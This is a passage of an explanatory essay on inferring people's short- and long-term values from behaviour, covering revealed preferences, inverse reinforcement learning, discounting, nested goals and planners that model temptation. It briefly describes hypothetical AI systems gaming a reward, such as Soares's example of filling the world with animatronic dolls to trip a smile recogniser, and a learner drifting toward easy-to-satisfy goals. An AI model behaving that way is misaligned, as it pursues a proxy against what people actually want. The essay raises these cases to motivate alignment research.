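# Inferring a person's short-term and long-term values from their behaviour

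## What it means to learn a person's values from their behaviour

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people value, mostly from what they do, so that programmers don't have to specify those values by hand. It draws on economics, where theorists have inferred preferences from purchases since the 1930s, and on a branch of machine learning that infers goals from observed actions. Much of the difficulty is that people care about things on very different timescales, from tonight's rest to the kind of life they want, and a single choice can bear on several of these at once.

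Suppose a household assistant program controls the television, the lights and the alarm clock, and its log shows that one user watches videos until 2 a.m. every night and gets up at 7. The assistant could queue the next video before the current one ends, or it could dim the lights at midnight. Which of these helps depends on what the user wants. The late hours may be the only quiet ones in the user's day, and worth being tired for, or the user may much prefer to sleep but keep failing to stop watching. The assistant can't tell which is true from the log alone, because it would be the same in both cases.

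Part of the difficulty is that people use the word "values" for two things. It can mean whatever drives a person's choices, including the urge to watch the next video. It can also mean what the person would name as their values after thinking it over, which is closer to everyday usage. In the discussion below *What is ambitious value learning?*, a 2018 essay by Rohin Shah, one commenter applies this distinction to themselves. They identify strongly with a set of considered life goals, and much less with the wants that an observer would infer by placing them in various environments and watching (a comfortable life, romance, the esteem of others). They grant that these wants do steer their behaviour. Sotala argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that no satisfactory definition of values exists and that the standard concept of preference is not an adequate substitute.

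### Revealed and stated preferences

That standard concept comes from economics. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson suggested defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) quotes his description of this as "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". In the simplest version, option X counts as at least as good as option Y for a person if they ever pick X from a set of options that also contains Y. A preference inferred this way is called a revealed preference. To be consistent, a person who picks X when Y is available must never pick Y and leave X from another set containing both. The viewer could go to bed each midnight but plays another video instead, and so has revealed a preference for videos over sleep. A strict follower of Samuelson's proposal would say that there is nothing more to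 learn about what the viewer prefers.

Most economists never went that far, and Samuelson may have changed his mind later. One of the encyclopedia's examples helps to explain why. Erna, a dinner guest, can take the last apple in the bowl or nothing, and she takes nothing. If the bowl had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her choices fail the consistency test, but they are reasonable because she is polite and does not want to take the last piece of fruit. An observer who describes her options as "apple" and "nothing" misses that taking the apple would be impolite. Beliefs cause a similar problem. Someone's choice of degree depends on where they think it will lead, so the choice is evidence of what they want only if the observer also knows what they believe.

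A stated preference is what a person says they want, such as when the viewer says over breakfast that they want to be asleep by eleven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two ways to interpret such a remark, either as one more piece of behaviour, on a par with watching the videos, or as a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind. If the assistant treats the remark as just more behaviour, a week of late nights easily outweighs it, whereas a report could be grounds for interpreting the whole week differently.

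There is good evidence that choices reflect more than what people want. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, contrast revealed preferences with normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They describe four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were in the plan six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were. Employees could join or stay out under both arrangements, so it is far more plausible that many of them never actively chose than that most wanted a pension under one arrangement and not under the other. A video service that automatically starts the next episode also sets a default, so some of the viewer's late nights may not be active choices either.

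Beshears and colleagues conclude that behaviour comes jointly from normative preferences and other factors, including "analytic errors, myopic impulses, inattention, passivity, and misinformation". They think an economist can still infer a person's interests from behaviour, given further assumptions about where the errors occur. For the assistant, the errors that matter most are lapses, which are choices that go against what the person wants on the whole, by their own standard.

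### Why learn values at all

Proponents of value learning think that writing values into a system directly would go worse than inferring them from behaviour, even though behaviour is an unclear source. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses an early proposal to train a simple recogniser of positive human emotions from faces, voices and body language, and then build a powerful system to produce as many of those emotions as possible. The best way to score highly on this goal is to manufacture enormous numbers of cheap animatronic dolls that set off the recogniser. The goal doesn't specify the size or moral worth of whatever is smiling, so maximising the count pushes both to extremes. If a rule prohibited dolls, the system would use the nearest remaining loophole, such as directly stimulating the pleasure centres in human brains.

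Soares offers an alternative by analogy with vision. Nobody can write by hand a rule that picks out cats in a video stream, but engineers can train a system to recognise them, and perhaps they could train one to recognise good outcomes too. He warns that the training data may leave out important cases. A training set of happy people (rated high) and suffering people (rated low) may contain no dolls because nobody thought to include any, and then the system has no guidance about dolls. Learning therefore moves the problem of omissions from the goal to the data, though it might also produce a system that detects where its data are sparse and asks for guidance.

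Shah gives a similar rationale, that even small errors in a hand-written goal can lead to bad results, whereas machine learning is good at using data to narrow down a vast space of hypotheses. He also distinguishes the ambitious version of the project from imitation, which at best matches human performance. An assistant that imitated the viewer would press play at 1 a.m., while one that knew what the viewer cared about could make better choices for them than they make for themselves. Shah set the idea out in order to argue against it, though, and he accepted an objection from a commenter on the essay. Because many goals fit the same actions, "learn it from people" is itself an instruction that somebody has to spell out and could get wrong.

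The best-known case for having machines learn people's values from their behaviour comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. The uncertainty is meant to provide most of the safety. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) retells one of his group's examples, in which a robot considers booking an expensive hotel room for its owner. It estimates that the room is worth somewhere between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot asks first, she will veto the room whenever it is worth less than nothing to her, which raises the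 expected worth above 10 (to 18, if every value in the range is equally likely). A robot that was certain of her wishes would not have this reason to ask.

### The formal set-up

To have a computer do this, researchers describe a person's situation with a few standard terms. A state is the person's situation at one moment, such as "1 a.m., on the sofa, alarm set for 7". An action is something the person can do there, such as playing another video or going to bed. A reward function, R, gives each state (or, in some versions, each action) a number according to how much the person wants it. A policy, π, is a rule that picks an action for each state. The viewer's policy is roughly to keep playing videos until 2 a.m. and then go to bed.

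The value function V is the total future reward that a person can expect from a given state onward if they follow their policy. Despite the name, it is a technical quantity and has little to do with "values" in the ordinary sense. For a person who starts in state s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on,

V(s₀) = expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards, meaning that it gives them less weight. A reward t steps away gets the weight γ^t. With γ = 0.9, each further step of delay reduces the weight by a tenth, whether the reward is one step away or fifty. This is called exponential discounting, and it goes back to another early paper of Samuelson's, from 1937. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) points out that Samuelson's paper was mainly about how to measure utility.

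Hyperbolic discounting instead gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k sets the steepness. With k = 1, delaying an immediate reward by one step halves its weight, but delaying a reward from ten steps away to eleven reduces its weight by only about 8%. Beshears and colleagues cite growing evidence that people discount more steeply over short delays than over long ones. A hyperbolic discounter can therefore plan in the morning to go to bed early and drop the plan that night.

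In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system receives a reward function and finds a policy that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations, as defined in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022). The advantage over copying the expert's policy is that a reward function can be used in new situations. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it as a succinct statement of an agent's preferences that stays useful when circumstances differ mildly from those in which the observer learned it. For example, knowing how much the viewer likes sleep would help the assistant on the viewer's first free morning in months, but a copy of their bedtime routine would not.

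*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) works out the case in which the observed person always acts optimally. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lay out the central step. An action is optimal in state s if it maximises the reward of s plus the discount factor γ times the expected value of the next state. The reward of s is the same whichever action the person takes, so the comparison depends only on the next state, whose expected value must be at least as high after the action the person takes as after any other. Every reward function that meets this condition in every state is a candidate explanation of the behaviour.

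There are always many reward functions under which a person's observed behaviour is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is one, because then no action is better than any other. Doubling all the rewards in a non-zero candidate gives another. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy, and they use heuristics that favour a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. These heuristics are the researchers' choice and add no information about the person. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, so a reward function is not identifiable from optimal behaviour in a single environment.

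### One inference, worked through

Real people don't always act optimally, so an observer needs some account of how their wants turn into actions. The usual name for this assumed process, biases included, is the planner. Perfect optimality is one planner. A more forgiving one, very common in this research, treats people as Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. For a one-off choice, the probability of picking option a is

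P(a) = exp(β·R(a)) / [sum of exp(β·R(b)) over all options b]

where β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high β they almost never miss the best option. With two options, one of them better by 1, and β = 1, the better option has probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73.

Now suppose the assistant also orders lunch and starts with two hypotheses that it considers equally likely: the user prefers salad to a burger by 1, or prefers a burger to salad by 1. The user picks salad on Monday and again on Tuesday. If salad is the favourite, the probability of two salads is 0.73 × 0.73, about 0.53. If the burger is the favourite, it is 0.27 × 0.27, about 0.07. Using Bayes' rule, the assistant weights each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the user's choices, so the salad hypothesis now has a probability of 0.53/(0.53 + 0.07), or 0.88. A third salad would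 raise that to 0.95, while a burger on Wednesday would lower it to 0.73.

The 0.88 depends as much on the assumed planner as on the lunches. With β = 0.2, two salads yield only 0.60, and with β = 5 they yield near certainty. If the user picked the dish they liked less 73% of the time, two salads would be evidence that they prefer the burger, and the probability that they prefer salad would fall to 0.12. More lunches would not fully fix this, because the formula uses only the product of β and the difference in reward. Someone who prefers salad by 2 with β = 0.5 orders it exactly as often as someone who prefers it by 1 with β = 1.

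The calculation also assumes that each day's error is independent of the last, which rules out habit. If the user orders on Tuesday whatever they ordered on Monday, the second salad adds almost no evidence. It also assumes that the user knew both dishes were available and that one of the two hypotheses is true.

Timescale matters for that last assumption. Suppose the user finds burgers tastier by 2 but also cares about their health, which favours salad by 3. The net preference is for salad by 1, so the calculation above can't distinguish this person from someone who just likes salad a little more and never thinks about health. An assistant planning a year of meals would benefit from knowing which of the two it was serving, but it can infer only the net preference from the lunch order.

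When a choice has delayed consequences, we also don't know how heavily the person discounts them. Suppose another video is worth 3 to the viewer now, and being tired eight hours later is worth −5. If they discount exponentially with γ = 0.95 per hour, the tiredness is worth about −3.3 now, and they go to bed. With γ = 0.9 it is worth about −2.2, and they play the video. Someone who barely minds being tired would play it too, so we can't tell the two viewers apart from this choice alone. Beshears and colleagues find the same ambiguity in household savings, where a low savings rate could come from people who foresee their future health costs correctly and discount them heavily, or from people who discount little and underestimate the costs.

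Long-term concerns are even harder to see, because a single act has so little effect on them. One burger barely affects a person's health, and one late night barely affects what kind of parent they become, so even a concern that matters enormously to someone may have little influence on a given choice. Russell also theorises, according to Quanta Magazine, that people approximate rationality by pursuing vague long-term goals through medium-term ones while giving most of their attention to their immediate circumstances. He considers the gap between this behaviour and rational choice one of the major obstacles to reconstructing what people want. If he is right, the viewer's log will contain much more evidence about what they wanted at midnight than about what they want for the next ten years.

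## Values as nested concerns, and the summary that settles trade-offs

The viewer who plays another video at 1 a.m. may also want sleep because it feels good, because they want to do well at work tomorrow, and because a good job is part of the life they want. Psychologists and AI researchers often describe values as nested in this way, with specific concerns inside more abstract ones. A concern is anything a person cares about, from sleep tonight to being a good parent, and its level is its place in the nesting. Higher levels are more abstract and usually cover more time.

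An option often helps a concern at one level and hurts a concern at another, but the person still has to choose. We can use "the summary" to mean the single overall assessment by which they compare such options. An assistant that learns from behaviour sees only the resulting choices. Whether it can infer the person's concerns from those choices depends partly on how the concerns and the summary are structured, and the evidence for that structure is uneven.

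### Early versions of the idea

Research on emotion already uses the word "concern" in roughly this sense. *Appraisal theories of emotion*, by Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, defines appraisal as the process that assesses what a situation means for a person's well-being, meaning whether it satisfies or obstructs their concerns. Concerns include needs, attachments, values, current goals and beliefs. The paper credits this conception to the psychologist Nico Frijda, one of its four authors. *Appraisal theory of emotions*, from the Austrian AI research institute OFAI, adds that concerns are dispositions that stay inactive while conditions remain within reasonable bounds. A person may not notice an unfulfilled concern until some event or thought turns it into a desire. This is a problem for value learning, because someone in good health may go for years without making a choice that shows how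 much they care about their health.

The idea of levels has roots in feedback theory, which *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, Clark and McFarland, 1960) applied to human behaviour. A feedback system, such as a thermostat, compares what it senses with a reference value and acts to reduce the difference. In a hierarchy of such systems, the higher ones act by setting reference values for the lower ones, much as wanting to be healthy sets a target for this week's exercise. *The Control of Perception*, by Powers, describes five orders of control system in turn before moving to higher levels. In *Levels of perception*, Powers (1992) acknowledged that the theory proposes what the levels are and how they relate, but not how each one derives from the level below.

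Carver and Scheier (1982) offered the approach in *Control theory* as a framework for personality, clinical and health psychology. In *Goals and Behavior*, Carver and Scheier (2012) wrote that a reference value is, for most practical purposes, the same thing as a goal. A form of psychotherapy also grew out of this work. The therapist watches for small interruptions in a client's speech, asks what the client was just thinking, and repeats this until the client can view two conflicting goals from a level above both.

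Höchli, Brügger and Messner (2018), in *How Focusing on Superordinate Goals Motivates Broad, Long-Term Goal Pursuit*, sort goals into three levels. Subordinate goals, such as doing 40 push-ups on Wednesday afternoon, are at the bottom. Intermediate goals, such as being in good physical shape, are in the middle. Superordinate goals, such as being healthy, are at the top and describe the kind of person someone wants to be. Several goals at one level can serve the same goal above, so good shape, enough sleep and a healthy diet all contribute to health. Höchli and her co-authors think superordinate goals are so close to values that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably.

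Similar schemes appear in writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Richard Ngo's essay *Value systematization* distinguishes between values, goals and strategies. Values are concepts a person finds desirable in themselves, such as freedom or love. Goals are outcomes that are specific instances of those values, such as having a good partner, and strategies are ways of achieving goals.

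### Three relations between concerns

The phrase "sits inside" can refer to at least three relations, which writers often confuse. Suppose a person with a day job takes an evening course because they hope to change careers, and they have a class tonight.

One concern can be a means to another. Attending tonight helps the person pass the course, which helps their career. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, illustrates this relation with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It came to value its queen more than its knights, but only because the queen usually helps it win, and it would give up the queen in a position where that led to a win. Likewise, a student who attends only to pass has no reason to go after learning that they have already passed.

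Going to the class may also be an instance of an ideal the person holds, such as being someone who keeps commitments. Going tonight is then part of being that person, rather than a cause of becoming one later. Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, similarly says that friendship, health and education make up a happy life, and that a person who wants to be happy should aim at those.

Then there is duration. Abstract concerns usually last longer, because being healthy takes many actions over many years and has no date of completion. But the two can come apart. Someone may be determined never to sell their grandmother's piano, which is a very specific concern that lasts for decades, or may want to be brave for the ten minutes of a speech, which is abstract and soon over. (Some writers put time first and treat values as intentions for the near and distant future.)

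These relations matter to an assistant because they predict different behaviour when circumstances change. Students with identical attendance records could respond differently if the college puts a recording online. A student who attends only as a means to an end can stay home and watch it the next day, but the recording is a poor substitute for a student who wants to keep a commitment or likes spending the evening with classmates.

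Real motives can be mixed. Ngo doubts that anyone can cleanly sort motivations into those with intrinsic value and those with only instrumental value, and his category of goals covers the fuzzy area between. Petersen's reason for the fuzziness is that a goal like "gather the purple berries" is both an instruction for the movements that carry it out and a hypothesis about how to stay fed. If experience shows that the hypothesis is wrong, the goal changes but the concern behind it does not.

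### The summary as a weighted sum

The simplest formal version of the summary multiplies an option's effect on each concern by a weight and adds up the results. For an option a,

S(a) = w₁·e₁(a) + w₂·e₂(a) + w₃·e₃(a) + …

where e₁(a) is the effect on concern 1 and w₁ is how much that concern counts. The person picks the option with the highest total.

Suppose that staying in tonight has effects of +4 on the student's rest, −1 on the course and 0 on the career, while going to class has effects of −2, +3 and +1. The numbers are invented for illustration. Here are the totals under three sets of weights:

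| Weights (rest, course, career) | Staying in | Going to class |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 3 | 4 − 1 + 0 = 3 | −2 + 3 + 3 = 4 |
| 1.5, 1, 3 | 6 − 1 + 0 = 5 | −3 + 3 + 3 = 3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 4 − 1 + 0 = 3 | −2 + 3 + 1 = 2 |

A student who gives their career a weight of 3 normally goes to class. If tiredness raises the weight of rest to 1.5, the same student stays in, because staying in scores 5 and going to class scores 3. A student who gives their career a weight of only 1 stays in even when not especially tired. So one evening at home could come from either a tired person who cares a lot about their career or a rested person who cares little about it.

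More generally, if the weight of the course is 1, the student stays in whenever six times the weight of rest is greater than four plus the weight of the career. From one evening at home, the assistant can infer that this inequality held, but many pairs of weights satisfy it. Further evenings help most if the student's tiredness varies and the assistant can measure it. If the student goes to class on an evening when rest has a weight of 1, the career must have a weight above 2, assuming that the student chose without error and the assumed effects are correct.

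Petersen shows how sensitive such sums can be to the weights with a story about Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Columbia University who had an offer from Harvard. Petersen imagines that Harvard scores 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, while Columbia scores 5, 6 and 9. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61, and with weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. In reality, Raiffa and his wife scored and weighted ten objectives. They then committed to the result in every way except formally and waited a week to see how they slept, which suggests that they didn't treat the total as final.

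A weighted sum cannot represent how concerns relate to each other. If the course matters to the student only because it helps the career, adding its effects to the career's effects counts one benefit twice. Going to class had won by 4 to 3, but if the course is removed from the first row of the table, staying in wins by 4 to 1. An observer who gets the list of concerns wrong will therefore get the weights wrong too, even with perfect records of what the person did.

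The formula also assumes that a unit of rest counts the same however much rest a person has had. Someone who has slept four hours a night all week may not accept any amount of career progress for another short night. Petersen considers more complex rules for an artificial agent, such as a penalty that grows exponentially if a component stays below a minimum for too long. Such rules are probably more realistic, but they require the observer to infer more.

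### The summary as a value function

The other formal version puts time at the centre. It scores an option by the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to:

total for action a = R(now, a) + γ·V(next state)

Suppose that going to class is worth −2 to the student tonight and 1 in every later week, while staying in is worth 4 tonight and changes nothing afterwards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per week, the later benefits of going add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + … = 9. Going is then worth 7 in total, more than the 4 for staying in, so the student goes. With γ = 0.8, the later benefits add up to only 4, so going is worth 2 and the student stays home. The two options are equally good when γ is about 0.86.

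Using a single γ is a strong assumption if different concerns have different horizons. Suppose a person averages two assessments, one with γ = 0.5 and one with γ = 0.95. Delaying an immediate reward by one step then reduces its weight by 27.5%, but delaying a reward from ten steps away to eleven reduces its weight by only about 5%. This pattern looks much like hyperbolic discounting, although both assessments discount exponentially.

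The value function leaves out the levels of a person's concerns. An extra reward of 1 every week has the same effect on the total whether it comes from a better salary or from pride in having kept a promise. A concern like being a good parent doesn't produce a reward on any particular date, so someone has to spread it over individual moments as reward to include it.

The two versions can be combined. If the reward at each moment is a weighted sum of features such as rest and progress, then the value function is a sum of those features' discounted totals, with the same weights. Many IRL systems take this form, which handles weights and time together but still produces a single number for each option. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that utility functions and preference orderings struggle to distinguish values from other signals. A large weight on videos could come from love of film or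 from an app that is hard to put down, and neither formula can distinguish between these causes.

### Evidence for the structure

Some of the evidence that people think at several levels comes from construal level theory, which holds that people represent distant things more abstractly than near ones. For example, someone might think of next year's evening course as "a new career", but of tonight's class as a cold bus ride and two hours on a plastic chair. If the theory is right, the same option could bring different concerns to mind depending on when the person considers it, and the summary could settle the trade-off differently each time.

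That isn't quite evidence for a hierarchy of goals, though. Höchli and colleagues point out that studies of construal level keep the goal fixed and vary how people think about it. Construal level theory also treats a person as being in either an abstract or a concrete mindset, whereas in a goal hierarchy a person holds goals at several levels at once.

More direct support comes from experiments that draw people's attention to a higher-level concern and measure the effect at lower levels. In one that Höchli and colleagues describe, participants primed with superordinate goals such as preserving nature put more weight on environmental features when choosing a television. In another, people who thought about why vitamins mattered to them took more vitamins over the next two weeks than people who didn't. Priming experiments in social psychology have a poor replication record, so the television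 result is weak evidence on its own. If it is right, a person's weights depend partly on what is on their mind, and an observer who estimates those weights in one context may be wrong about them in another.

People may also differ in how nested their goals are. *The Structure of Goals*, a dissertation, reports two studies that measured how far each participant's goals formed a hierarchy. Frustrating events were less likely to increase the urge to quit in people with more hierarchical goals, and negative feedback about progress harmed only those without such a structure. An assistant that assumed every user's goals form the same neat hierarchy would presumably misread some users.

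Evidence for the summary comes mostly from neuroscience. Many reinforcement learning systems have an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which trains the actor using estimates of future reward. Seth Herd's *Human preferences as RL critic values* reviews research on the brain's dopamine system, which seems to work much like a critic. If a red light always comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets food, the mouse's dopamine response gradually moves from the food to the light. If food follows the light only half the time, the light produces about half as much dopamine, and the food, when it comes, produces about half its usual response.

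A summary has to compare unlike things, and some findings Herd cites suggest that the dopamine system does this. In human brain scans, social and monetary rewards produce similar activity. Monkeys release dopamine when they are about to get information about an upcoming drink of water, even though the information doesn't change the drink's size or likelihood. These results are consistent with a common scale but don't establish one, since two kinds of reward can activate the same region without the brain trading one for the other at a fixed rate. Most of the precise data also come from animals predicting rewards a few seconds away, and Herd acknowledges that there are no direct data on how the system handles abstract ideas.

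The dopamine response adjusts to recent experience, which complicates any attempt to infer values from it. Four pellets produce a large response if they are the most an animal has received so far, but only around four tenths of that response if it has recently received ten. Herd concludes that humans aren't maximising any single quantity, because what counts as good depends on their past experience.

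### Where the summary and the upper levels come from

Herd extrapolates from these findings to the bold hypothesis that when a person says they value freedom, their concept of freedom triggers dopamine release, as the red light does in the mouse. Values would then be estimates of discounted future reward, as in machine learning, but attached to more abstract representations. The levels would form a continuum from "write this function next" to "freedom", with the critic assigning each a value in context. But a brain that could reward itself merely by imagining freedom would have little reason to do anything else. Herd thinks the critic can learn to distinguish imagining freedom from making a plan that is likely to produce it.

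A commenter on the essay objects that this puts a person's values in the wrong place. Heroin would strongly excite the commenter's reward system, but they don't prefer it. Their aversion comes from their history and is stored in the actor, so someone who extracted only the reward circuitry would conclude that they wanted the drug. Herd replies that when people think ahead, the critic evaluates the outcomes they predict, and it scores the prospect of an addict's life very badly. He accepts that the result depends on whether the person thinks of withdrawal at all. This is a large concession for value learning, because it means the critic's output reflects a person's long-term concerns only when they have the consequences in mind.

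On Herd's account, the upper levels are learned predictions of reward. Ngo describes a process, value systematization, that could generate them from a person's existing concerns. In this process, people learn to represent their previous values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. Someone who dislikes litter, oil spills and logging may come to see all three as humans harming nature, and to think of themselves as an environmentalist. The process trades off simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, the wish to preserve one's existing values and goals. Utilitarians, who mainly care about maximising welfare, have gone a long way towards simplicity, and they have to accept some conclusions that most people reject.

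Values can also become more specific, which Ngo calls value concretization. For example, a person may start out wanting a successful career in general and end up caring about one particular ambition. So the levels needn't form from the bottom up, and a person's values can change as they form. Ngo also observes that the drive to systematize is strong in morality and weak elsewhere, and that people rarely feel the need for a theory of their taste in food. When two unsystematized concerns conflict, a person can go with whichever feels stronger at the time. An assistant that looked for a general principle behind every food choice would often be looking for one that doesn't exist.

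Systematization also makes the upper levels hard to infer from the lower ones. A student who has so far cared about good marks, a tidy CV and praise from teachers could systematize these into a love of learning or a desire for status. Both fit the student's past concerns equally well, but they would lead to different choices once the exams are over.

Petersen begins with an old puzzle about whether anyone can learn a final value. Learning means correcting oneself against a standard, so if a person corrects a supposedly final value, the standard they used must be their real final value. He answers that final values can be abstract enough that a person has to work out what they involve. Dickens's Scrooge could have always had the goal of being happy without understanding what that meant, and then discovered that spreading cheer served it better than hoarding money.

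Petersen suggests that such an abstract value arises from a blend of many simple ones. He compares this with a frog that snaps at small dark moving objects. Its target could be flies, but it could also be dark spots in general. If the frog also had a sense of smell, good hearing and infrared vision, and snapped only when they all agreed, far fewer candidates would remain. Similarly, a reward for smiling faces alone would not point an AI towards happiness, since Soares's animatronic dolls would also earn it. If laughter, contented sighs, verbal reports, brain scans and an absence of coercion all counted too, Petersen says the best way to satisfy them together may be to work out what usually underlies them, though he admits that nobody knows the recipe. He also warns that a learner able to adjust its own goals will tend towards goals that are easy to satisfy, like a person who decides that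 the grapes out of reach were probably sour.

Blending many simple signals suggests that the summary might be complicated. Gunnar Zarncke's *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, from January 2026, argues that learning human values is feasible only if it isn't. His proposal is that evolution compressed human motivation into a small number of narrow channels, so that the rewards driving behaviour vary along perhaps ten dimensions rather than a thousand. He supports this with a result from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng on how many demonstrations are enough for a learner to perform nearly as well as an expert:

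m ≥ 2k / [ε(1 − γ)]² × ln(2k/δ)

Here m is the number of demonstrations, k is the number of features in the reward function, ε is the tolerated shortfall and δ is the probability of failure. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, a thousand features require about 21 billion demonstrations and ten features require about 120 million. This is a reduction by a factor of nearly 180, which Zarncke rounds to 200. He says he is confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

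The direction is reasonable, since fewer unknowns usually take less data to estimate. But the formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and a learner may need fewer. It also assumes that the observer already knows what the features are, and a learner can perform as well as the expert without recovering the true weights. Changing the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.9 makes every figure a hundred times smaller, so 1.2 million demonstrations suffice for ten features. On this formula, lengthening the horizon from roughly ten steps to a hundred increases the number of demonstrations about as much as going from ten features to several hundred. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to learn long-term values in particular.

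Zarncke and a commenter who agrees with him also point to findings about language models. In one study, keeping four components of a model's internal activity reproduced nearly the full effect of its preference training. Other studies found that one or a few directions inside a model control whether it behaves badly across many unrelated topics. Another commenter replies that such a direction only indicates how good something is according to an understanding of goodness the model already has. The commenter adds that a model probably has very few directions for "elephant" too, but sending an alien a single number wouldn't explain what elephants are.

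## The view that a good enough model of how people plan will reveal their values

The viewer's late nights suggest a preference for videos over sleep only if people choose what they want, apart from some random error. Many researchers think this assumption is wrong but behaviour is still good evidence of values. They think an observer could infer the viewer's values from the same log by using a planner (the assumed process that turns wants into actions) that includes habits, false beliefs and temptations.

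The main argument for this view is that human errors are systematic. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. An observer who treats all error as noise will conclude that this person wants to smoke, and will predict the smoking very well. But people who want to quit often also take precautions, such as leaving their cigarettes at home or paying for a course, which look like mistakes to an observer with no notion of temptation. A model of planning that includes temptation explains both the smoking and the precautions, so it should fit the whole record better and also get the person's values right.

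Supporters of this view don't need the model of planning to be perfect. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) make a related argument that machine learning should put less emphasis on guaranteeing that causal models are identifiable and more on building models that are good enough to act on. To reveal values, though, a good enough model must do more than predict behaviour, because an observer who thinks a smoker wants to smoke already predicts well, even if the smoker wants to quit.

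### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues built a planner that includes both false beliefs and temptation. A simulated person walks around a grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. The person discounts future rewards hyperbolically, so their plans can change as a reward gets closer. Evans and colleagues call people naive if they expect to keep ranking their options as they do today, and sophisticated if they correctly predict that their ranking will change.

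Alice, who is naive, sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the steepness k is 1, so a reward d steps away is divided by 1 + d. The doughnut is worth 5 to her and is six steps away, while the cafe is worth 10 and is nine steps away. At the start, the cafe scores 10/10 = 1 and the doughnut 5/7 = 0.71, so she heads for the cafe. At the door of the shop, the doughnut scores 5 and the cafe, still three steps away, scores 10/4 = 2.5, so she goes in. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated. She knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If that route takes 11 steps, the cafe scores 10/12 = 0.83 at the start, which still beats the doughnut's 0.71.

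An observer can use this reasoning in reverse. Alice's first steps imply the cafe is worth more than about 7 to her, and her stop implies it is worth less than 20. But both limits depend on k, so someone who likes the cafe more but discounts more steeply could take the same walk.

Evans and colleagues therefore infer a person's values, beliefs and way of planning together. Each hypothesis specifies how much the person values each restaurant, which ones they believe are open, whether and how steeply they discount, whether they foresee their own changes of mind, and how noisy their choices are. The researchers then use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis from the observed walks, as in the lunch example. In one test case, a person eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the cafe once, after taking Beth's detour. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers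 the cafe, whereas counting choices would favour doughnuts. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

Three experiments tested whether such inferences are reasonable by asking people to make them. In the first, 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information and had already seen two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. In the second, 71 participants saw one of the walks without this background and wrote their own explanations. The model and the participants agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation, but both ranked time inconsistency below false beliefs and ordinary preferences. For example, Alice might not have known about a nearer branch of the doughnut shop, or Beth might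 have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. In the third, 50 participants saw the two doughnut trips and the cafe trip, and 54% of them inferred a preference for the cafe.

That last figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so it isn't clearly different from an even split, though it suggests that people don't simply count choices. But the walkers were fictional and had no true preferences to check the model against, so its agreement with human judges could mean that it makes the same mistakes they do. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for further work. The second experiment is also a reason for caution, because participants favoured a lapse as the explanation only when they already had other evidence about what the walker liked. The "long term" in this model is also very short, since each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another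 a single step later.

### Plans made of familiar skills

People also simplify their decisions by relying on things they know how to do. Someone who needs to cross a city might choose between walking and taking a taxi without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if cycling would be fastest. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to show how a simple model of planning goes wrong. An observer who assumes that the person considered the bicycle has to explain why they rejected it, and may conclude that they like sitting in taxis.

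Researchers in reinforcement learning call a multi-step skill of this kind an option. An option consists of a rule for choosing actions, a set of states in which it can start, and a probability of stopping in each state. For example, "take a taxi to the station" starts at the kerb and stops at the station. A single action, such as moving north, counts as an option that stops after one step.

In Cundy and Filan's model, a person is Boltzmann-rational in choosing among skills. The formula is the same as in the lunch example, but the reward of each dish is replaced by the total reward the person can expect from using a skill and then continuing to choose in the same fallible way. A person could still find the best route one step at a time, but this would take a long run of good choices, while using a familiar skill takes only one good choice, so the model predicts that people often settle for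 a decent routine.

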